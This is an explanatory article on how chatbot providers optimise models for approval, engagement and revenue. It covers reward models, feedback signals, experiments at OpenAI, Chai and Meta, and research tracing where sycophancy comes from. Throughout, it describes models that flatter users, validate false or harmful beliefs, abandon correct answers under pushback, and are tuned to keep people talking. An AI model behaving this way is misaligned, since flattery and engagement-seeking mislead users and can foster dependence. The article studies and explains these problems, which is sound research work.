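# What AI Assistants and Companions Are Optimised For, and Who Governs It

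## What it means for a chatbot to be optimised

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI are computer programs that reply to people in ordinary language. Their providers, the companies that offer them to the public, shape those replies by choosing something measurable and trying to increase it, such as the share of answers that users like, the number of people who come back the next week, subscription income, or how closely the answers follow a written set of rules. An optimisation objective is any quantity that a provider tries to increase in this way, whether through training, release decisions or the work of a product team. The term does not imply that the model wants anything. The objective belongs to the people and procedures that shape the model, and its effects show in what the model writes.

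What a chatbot is optimised for can change how it answers the same question. For example, a user might write that she has come to hate her job, has nothing else lined up and is thinking of resigning tomorrow, and ask whether she should. A system tuned for immediate approval will tend to back her, saying that leaving takes courage and that she should trust her instincts. One tuned for return visits may be just as warm, but end by asking about her manager and offering to talk again tomorrow evening. One tuned to finish tasks will write her resignation letter. A system trained on rules about respecting users' choices might set out some considerations and leave the decision to her. One tuned to how she is doing a year later, if anyone could measure that, would probably ask about her savings first.

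These examples are exaggerated, since real systems mix many objectives. But all five replies could be free of false statements, and each would suit somebody. Neither she nor an outside expert could tell from a single reply which quantity the chatbot had been optimised for.

### From raw text to a model that answers

Training starts with pre-training, in which a developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in a fitting style. If it is given the question about the job, it may produce an answer, or it may produce three more questions of the same kind, like those on an advice forum. So far it has been trained only to predict text, and that objective does not favour good advice over bad.

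Everything after that is post-training, which shapes how the model answers people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

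Reinforcement learning gives a model only a score, without the examples to copy that fine-tuning provides. The model can therefore learn ways of scoring well that nobody wrote down or intended.

The score combines several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. Correctness can dominate for a sum in arithmetic, but the woman with the job has asked a question with no set answer to check against, so correctness counts for little and the softer signals decide more of the reply. The choice of weights probably matters most in personal advice, where it is also hardest to check.

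### Four places where an objective acts

An objective can affect what a user sees at four points: the reward used in training, the choice of which version to release, the product team's metrics, and the design around the model.

A change in the reward has the broadest effect on a model because it alters the weights, and so changes behaviour in every conversation, including kinds that nobody tested. It is also fairly slow, because it takes a new round of post-training and testing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the first year after the model's launch.

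Training often yields several candidate models, and the developer has to choose between them. OpenAI described evaluating candidates with standard test sets, safety checks and hands-on testing by experienced staff, known internally as "vibe checks". It then ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions. A small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This kind of selection takes days or weeks and cannot create a behaviour that no candidate has. But if each winner becomes the starting point for the next round, repeated selection works like a slow form of training, with the A/B metrics as its reward.

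Product metrics affect a chatbot's behaviour indirectly. On 3 December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main measure would now be "time-discounted revenue", meaning expected future income, discounted more the further off it is. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, relays Bloomberg's report of the memo, in which staff are also asked to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it and to plan around six months rather than two years. Such a memo can change which features get engineers and, some months later, which candidates and reward signals exist, but it does not immediately change how any model behaves. Of the four, a new product metric probably takes the longest to affect users, and its effects are probably the hardest to trace back to it.

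The design around the model leaves the weights alone. It includes:

- the system prompt, a text of instructions that the provider places ahead of every conversation;
- memory, which carries facts from one conversation into the next;
- notifications, which bring the user back to the app;
- the persona, meaning the name, character and voice that the model presents.

A chatbot with memory can mention, in its reply about the job, that she also wanted to quit in March. The app can send a notification the next morning to follow up on her talk with her manager. Writing the persona as a devoted best friend will change the advice without any retraining. Providers can make some of these changes within hours. When OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, but took about 24 hours more to restore the earlier model.

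### Proxies, and what happens when they are pushed

When the chatbot replies, nobody can score whether she was right to leave, so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. A thumbs-up stands in for real help. Engagement, meaning how much people use a product in time, messages, sessions or return visits, often stands in for value to the user. In Constantin's account, Brockman's memo had a different target, revenue, and classed weekly users among the "proxy metrics" because turning them into revenue takes a further step. Revenue is itself a rather distant proxy for value to the user.

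Proxies are unavoidable, and most work tolerably well until people push them hard as targets. They then stop tracking what they stood for. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

Thumbs-up ratings show how this works. Suppose a user's rating is the sum of how useful an answer is and how agreeable it is to read, and that both follow bell curves across the possible answers, with agreeableness having three times the spread of usefulness. If ρ is the correlation between the two, each extra point of rating brings on average (1 + 3ρ)/(10 + 6ρ) points of usefulness. When they are uncorrelated, this is a tenth of a point, so selecting for ratings still helps, but nine tenths of the gain is in agreeableness. When the user has a bad plan, agreeable answers tend to be less useful, so ρ is negative. If ρ is below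 minus one third, selecting for higher ratings makes the answers less useful. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the bias is real. OpenAI concedes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what is warranted. Agreement is sometimes warranted, as when a chatbot tells a user that she is right to leave an employer who has stopped paying her. A test for sycophancy therefore needs an independent standard for what answer is warranted, and for personal questions there is often no such standard.

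Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on it for emotional support in a way that is hard to give up or that displaces other people. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on Replika, a companion app, in which users came to see the chatbot as a partner with needs of its own and felt obliged to it. Heavy use alone does not amount to dependence. Someone who spends hours a day working on a novel with a chatbot may stop without regret, while someone who uses one for only ten minutes every night may be unable to sleep without it. An engagement metric would rank the novelist higher and would not show which user is dependent.

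### Assistants and companions

An assistant is a general chatbot offered for tasks and questions, such as ChatGPT. A companion is a chatbot offered for a continuing personal relationship, such as Replika or Character.AI. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, Rijo (2026) distinguishes the two by how a conversation ends. An assistant's session closes after it answers, while a companion remembers earlier conversations, raises subjects unprompted and never quite finishes. Companions use the same general kind of large language model as assistants, but add a persona, a memory store and human-like cues. Court documents from December 2024 list the cues at Character.AI, including typing indicators, pauses that imitate a person composing a message, and "um" and "uh" in speech, none of which improves the answer, according to Rijo.

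The distinction between assistants and companions suggests different objectives. A provider of assistants can at least claim to aim at finishing tasks, after which the user leaves. According to Rijo, companion providers measure commercial success by the depth and duration of the user's relationship with the chatbot. California and New York both define companions in law, but they use different tests.

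In use, though, the distinction between assistants and companions is less clear. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI in the United States. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used terms such as friend, companion or romantic partner when asked to describe the relationship in their own words. Among those who had given another main reason, the share was still 46.8%. Some of this is surely storytelling, as the paper acknowledges. A user playing out a romance with a fictional character may call it a partner only as part of the story. Still, a survey that asked only for people's main purpose would miss most of the relational use.

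People also use general-purpose assistants for companionship. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed Americans who use general-purpose AI models for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the past six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. These figures cover use for any purpose, so they do not show where the personal conversations took place, but they make it unlikely that most of them happened on dedicated companion apps. Nineteen per cent had named their chatbot, and 28% had told it how to treat them. Some also reported behaviour one would expect from the objectives above. Thirty-five per cent said the chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes wanted to keep them talking. These are the impressions of users, who cannot see what a provider was trying to increase.

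### How many people, and for what

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, by OpenAI's count. About 100 million of them pay, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). Advertising now helps cover the cost of serving most of the rest. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts ad income at an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. The user count may overstate the number of people, since Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers which says that one person can be counted more than once if they use several accounts or devices, or delete their cookies. Even so, the dedicated companions are far smaller. Character.AI had a little over 20 million monthly users in May 2026, by Rijo's figures.

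Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half use chatbots, roughly a quarter use them daily, and 44% use ChatGPT. The most common uses are finding information and work. According to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 42% of adults use them to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, that 10% is about one in five users. Of all adults under 30, one in five gets emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Among American teenagers, the figure is 12%, according to another Pew study reported by Silberling (2026) in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*.

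Other surveys arrive at much higher numbers, mostly because they count more things:

- The Imagining the Digital Future Center puts its group of "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but a person qualifies by having used AI for amusement, and that was the most common of the seven qualifying purposes.
- The UK's AI Security Institute found that 33% of 2,028 British participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. Regular use was much rarer, at 8% weekly and 4% daily, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025.
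- Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world, and 33% reported having an AI companion, according to the news report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

Pew's 10% is the best current figure for the share of American adults who use chatbots for emotional support in the narrow sense, because the question is specific and the sample represents that whole population. The broader surveys are better read as measuring how many people occasionally bring something personal to a chatbot.

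A tenth of one country's adults confide in systems whose objectives most of them have never seen. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users is 12 million people, so a change in tone too slight for any single user to notice can still affect a great many conversations like the one about the job. How do these objectives affect users, who sets them, and who should check them?

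## How users' reactions become training rewards

A user who asks whether to resign tomorrow may get a reply telling her to save three months' rent first. She can give it a thumbs down, ask for another answer, pick the friendlier of two answers shown side by side, close the app, or come back the next evening. The provider can log each reaction, turn it into a number, and use that number to change how the model answers the next person who asks the same question.

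Providers usually turn users' reactions into training rewards through a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They need these predictions because users react to only some of the answers they read, while training requires scores for many new answers that nobody has read. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, divides the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then use the reward model to change the language model. In the classic version, paid annotators supply the preferences, but a provider with many users can collect preferences from them instead.

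### What a provider can record

| Reaction | What it labels | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, heart, star rating | One answer, as good or bad | The user may be rating the whole conversation, or saying goodbye |
| Choice between two answers | A pair, one chosen and one rejected | Tone may decide the choice when the user cannot judge the content |
| Length of the conversation | Each answer, by whether more messages followed | The user may stop because she has what she needs |
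| Regenerated answer | The discarded answer, as bad | She may have disliked good advice |
| Return visit | No single answer | Habit, need and dependence all bring people back |

Some reactions are far more common than others. Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, reported in an undated account of its training that users regenerated about 20% of responses, edited 3% and rated 1%. The app was then serving over 70 million responses a day. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, praised only about 0.1% of its messages with a heart. Much of the data therefore comes from behaviour that people do not think of as feedback.

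Return visits are probably closest to what a business wants, but they are hard to train on. Someone who is still using the app after a month may have read hundreds of answers, and nothing shows which of them brought her back. Providers therefore look for quicker signals that correlate with returning. Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active in the second week, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. This does not show that pleasing answers cause people to return, since people who already like the product may both give hearts and stay. But the correlation was one of the team's reasons for choosing hearts as its training signal, so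 rewarding approval can be an indirect way of training for engagement.

### Fitting the reward model

When the training signal is users' reactions to single answers, the reward model is a classifier. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest message, the answer, and a label of 1 if the user had given the answer a heart and 0 otherwise. Because hearts are so rare, they raised the share of positive examples to 10%. The trained model estimates the probability that a new answer will get a heart. It also picked up some of the signal's flaws. It sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, because few people give a refusal a heart, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

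For choices between two answers, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the conversation so far, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the score that the reward model gives to A. The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that users will split evenly. It predicts that 73% will choose A if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher.

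At first the reward model's scores are more or less arbitrary. Training then goes through the recorded choices and adjusts the model to reduce the average of this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. After many such corrections, the model can score answers that no user has compared.

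The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same message, so scores from different conversations are not comparable. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this caused a problem when Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. Meta wanted extra training on prompts that the model handled badly, so it looked for prompts with low average scores. But long conversations scored low whatever their quality, and the method picked role-play and romantic prompts four times too often. Meta switched to prompts whose answers varied widely in score.

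Comparisons between two answers still have an advantage over thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers. Both answers respond to the same message, so the effects of the topic and the user's mood largely cancel out. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model trained on single reactions could score well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer.

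Neither kind of data shows whether the person was a good judge. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. The user who clicks to rate an answer is nearly always the one who wrote the prompt, so the woman who wants to resign, for example, is judging advice about her own plan.

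Reward models are also less accurate than the formula might suggest. Meta's best one for its characters agreed with annotators on 75% of pairs of answers from recorded conversations and 65% of pairs from live ones, where guessing would get 50%. But a reward model can be wrong about many individual answers and still steer the average user's experience quite reliably, because averages are easier to predict. When Han and colleagues scored the answers of ten candidate models to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, the average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests.

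### Using the reward to change the model

The reward model's scores now drive the reinforcement learning. The usual objective is to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

π is the model in training, and π₀ is the starting model. π(y | x) is the probability that π writes answer y after conversation x. E means the average over conversations from the training set and over the answers that π writes to them, so the first term is the average reward. The second average, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as π drifts from π₀. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

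If training reached the exact optimum, each answer's new probability would be its old one times e^(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.5, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 1.2 times as likely as the other, a change few users would notice. With β at 0.05, it becomes about 7.4 times as likely. The same users' preferences can therefore change a model's behaviour slightly or give it a new personality, depending on the value of β, which only the developer sees.

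Developers accept this tradeoff because a reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to its training data. On other answers, it may give high scores to text that nobody would like. Nie and colleagues had this problem with the twelfth version of their model. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but in the live test use per active user fell by 2.9%. They have since tried to keep that win rate below 65%.

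They also now penalise drift from a running average of the model's initial and later versions, instead of from the initial version alone. Each step stays small, but the steps can add up over many versions, and Meta went through 15.

### Adding up several signals

Developers usually combine users' reactions with other signals, most simply as a weighted sum of scores:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

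Each r is the score on one signal, such as correctness, safety or predicted thumbs ratings, and each w is the weight the developer gives that signal.

Suppose a candid reply to the woman with the job scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the candid reply's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering reply's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The two tie at w = 0.375. Above that, the flattering reply scores higher, which can happen while the main reward still has more than half the weight.

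The drift penalty makes the switch from candid to flattering replies more gradual, but a modest change in the thumbs weight can still cause it. If these are the only two possible replies, both start out equally likely, and β is 0.05, then by the formula above the trained model flatters 23% of the time at a thumbs weight of 0.3, 60% at 0.4 and 88% at 0.5.

The spread of the scores matters as much as the weights. The flattering reply starts to win when the thumbs model's weight passes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375, which is the candid reply's lead on the main reward divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering reply's lead on the thumbs model. If the thumbs model's scores were spread twice as widely, the flattering reply would win from a weight of 0.23. So a provider could publish its weights and outsiders would still know rather little about which signal dominates.

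Han and colleagues tested different weights on real users. In three otherwise identical training runs, they weighted helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Unlike in the sum above, each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts. With hearts weighted at 0.1, users gave 9.7% more hearts and the average helpfulness score fell by about 4%. At 0.3, they gave 28% more hearts and the helpfulness score fell by about 16%. Hearts are so rare that the larger gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, which seems too few to justify losing that much helpfulness.

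The heart-trained models also said goodbye more often, with the share of responses containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8% at the highest weight. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A reward for continued conversation would presumably have had the opposite effect, so a provider's choice of reaction can matter as much as the weight it gives that reaction.

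### Head-to-head comparisons at OpenAI

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports a shift within OpenAI towards one-click feedback from users and away from professional evaluations. The full text, which Low (2025) reposted on a blog in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, calls the method behind GPT-4o "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers to compare, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal.

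People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on this signal hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. These versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, which one of these people called a "'wow' bump".

LM Arena is weaker confirmation than it looks, because its votes measure nearly the same thing OpenAI had trained on. The flat science scores are stronger evidence. A user's choice between two answers indicates which is correct only when the user can recognise the correct one. On hard questions most people cannot, although they can always tell which answer they enjoyed more.

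Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers, encouraged by GPT-4o's success, kept using them in later updates. "You are training a language model to copy the users," one person told the Journal, and the algorithm can then "max out the score". OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, and said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful.

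The account relies mostly on unnamed insiders and does not give the formula or the weights, so it is unknown whether LUPO used a Bradley–Terry model. The broad picture is still credible. OpenAI itself wrote that the update it withdrew in April 2025 had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, and that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward. Later that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff for "better use of user signals".

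### Chai Research's experiment

The most open account of a companion provider training for engagement is an early paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). It describes experiments on Chai, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The paper states that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is.

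Their chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. They then took labels for the reward model from what users did anyway:

- An answer counted as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, usually one or two.
- An answer counted as bad if the user regenerated it.
- An answer counted as good if a user who was asked for a rating gave it enough stars out of four.

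Star ratings were the least useful, probably because 84% of them were four stars. Reward models that predicted whether an answer would get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, while one that predicted whether it would get four had no clear effect, so avoiding bad answers evidently mattered more than finding the best ones.

In the system Irvine and colleagues tested, the chatbot generated four candidate answers to each message, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. It limits drift without a penalty term, because choosing from four candidates can make an answer at most four times as likely as before. Using sixteen candidates lengthened conversations by another 14% but took four times as much computing. When the team added a one-second delay, conversations became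 3% shorter.

They then followed groups of new users for thirty days. Each group had a different reward model, except for a comparison group that had none. Retention here means the share of users active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
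| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward for continuing produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Conversation length was therefore a rather weak proxy for retention, although the paper's abstract says that an increase in length of up to 70% translated into the 30% gain in retention. People seem to have returned more often to a chatbot that seldom annoyed them than to one that prolonged their conversations.

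These figures are all relative, and Irvine and colleagues do not give the underlying retention rate. If 10% of the comparison group were still active on day 30, for example, the best version would have kept 13%. The margins of error are about 4.5 percentage points, small enough to make the overall effect convincing. But the paper is a rough draft in places, with a few results still marked "X", and the researchers measured only use and ratings, not whether the users who stayed were better off.

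Training the reward model on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added about 5. If more data still helps more than a bigger reward model now that models are much larger, a popular app has an advantage that a newcomer cannot easily buy, because the popular app's users produce the labels.

### What companion providers have disclosed since

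Chai Research calls retention its "north star" and uses conversation length as an approximation that is easier to measure. The company reports that it tried training one reward model per signal and adding up their scores, but this did no better than a single model trained on a joint label, so it kept the simpler design. A joint label has no explicit weights to inspect, because the trade-off between signals is built into the definition of a good answer.

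A follow-up from Chai, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), also compares chatbots by engagement and day-30 retention, with at least 10,000 users in each group. The chatbots included GPT-3.5, which was then a leading OpenAI model, and a system that combined three smaller models. *CHAI AI the research lab has now trained a social LLM*, a June 2025 company press release published by WFMJ, also credits training on users' preferences with longer retention. Chai Research's *Applied Research*, an undated page on its website, says better AI increases metrics including engagement and monetization. None of these sources describes reward labels and results in as much detail as the 2023 paper.

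Character.AI and Replika, the better-known companions, have disclosed less, and Nie and colleagues call the design and methods of both "opaque". Meta's account of its own characters is therefore the fullest recent one, and it covers signals that failed as well as those that worked. The team trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. It concluded that none of these signals was suitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the model trained on thumbs scored long answers above such questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes, so the model learned to reward flattery.

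Meta's main reward therefore came from trained annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. Users' reactions still influenced which answers the next version learned to imitate. The team chose these from several sampled answers, using a ranking that included the predicted chances of a reply and of a thumbs-up.

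## What models learn when trained on user approval

People tend to react well to agreeable answers, and the reward model that Meta trained on thumbs ratings learned to score flattery highly. Researchers disagree about whether this explains why chatbots flatter people. Some trace sycophancy mainly to the preferences of the users and annotators who judge answers. Others point to different decisions by developers, such as which texts a model imitates and what information about the user they give it. If the second group is right, a provider could stop training on feedback and its chatbot might still tell the woman who wants to resign to trust her instincts.

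### Evidence that people reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed support for the preference explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that all five were sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answers. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

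The team then looked for a cause in hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also helped, but an answer can't have both advantages when the user is wrong.

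Claude 2's reward model similarly scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Reinforcement learning against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2 but not others. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too. They attributed sycophancy to human preferences only "in part", a qualification that many later papers dropped.

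*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) identifies when training on a biased reward increases sycophancy. When a user holds a false belief, the model can agree with her or correct her. If training optimises only lightly for the reward, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Public reward models scored agreeing answers higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a false belief. Best-of-N sampling, the method Chai used, increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

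The size of the effect also depends on the starting model. If the reward doubles the odds of agreement, a model that agreed 50% of the time will agree 67% of the time, but one that agreed 2% of the time will agree only 4% of the time. Preference training can therefore greatly amplify an existing tendency, but the theory does not explain where that tendency came from.

### Sycophancy before preference training

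*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin by testing models at each stage of training. This is impossible with ChatGPT or Claude, whose providers release only finished models. The paper uses SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), three small models whose developers published the intermediate versions.

Each version took three tests. The first measures how often a user's rebuttals move the model from a correct answer in mathematics or medicine to a wrong one. In the second, users describe themselves and their opinions, then ask which of two positions the model supports, so a score of 50% would be neutral. The third uses personal questions and moral dilemmas to measure how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. The woman's question about her job fits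 this third test. All scores are percentages, and a higher score means the model is more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
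| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Scores on personal advice rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on opinions for OLMo 3, came after preference training, when the developers rewarded the model for correct answers to checkable tasks rather than for anyone's approval.

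Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly training examples activated a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user. Pushing a model along this direction changed how sycophantic its answers were. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning datasets, and those built around personas tended to score high.

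This comparison of volumes is weaker evidence than the test scores, because an answer to imitate and a comparison between two answers may affect a model differently. Also, in all three model families, the preferred answers activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones did, as Sharma and colleagues would have predicted.

A more serious problem is that larger commercial models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data. A small model that imitates them could pick up the effects of human preferences indirectly, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Their models also never trained on the reactions of a live product's users, so the results do not show what happens when a provider gives heavy weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

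### Agreement when the user is wrong

Tests of sycophancy often count agreement as a fault even when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate justified agreement from sycophancy. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each answer validated it. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time.

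The researchers applied it to three datasets of human preferences. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

| Dataset | Who judged the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
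| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally validating. Much of the preference for validation also involved claims that deserved it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them.

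This is a fair reading of the overall figures, but the +23.4 for Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) deserves more attention. Its voters are ordinary users who judge answers to their own prompts, and of the three datasets it is the closest to what a provider collects from a live chatbot. Its voters also show the strongest preference for validation where the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. This fits John Schulman's suspicion about people who judge answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

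### Reconciling the findings

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of five model families on multiple-choice questions. In some tests the user suggested a wrong answer with the question, and in others only after the model had answered correctly.

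They also separated the pressure on a model from how firmly it held its answer. The lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one is

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is the amount by which the user's suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so a push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Post-training multiplied the models' typical leads by about 2 to 20. A post-trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model even if the user's suggestion produces just as large a push.

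Base models already deferred to a suggestion that came with the question, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. This tendency comes from pre-training, perhaps because an expert's claim in ordinary text is often a good clue to what comes next. When a user only expressed doubt about a correct answer, however, base models mostly kept it, while every post-trained model gave it up more often than its base model did. This change was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then weakened it in Tülu 3 and strengthened it in OLMo 2.

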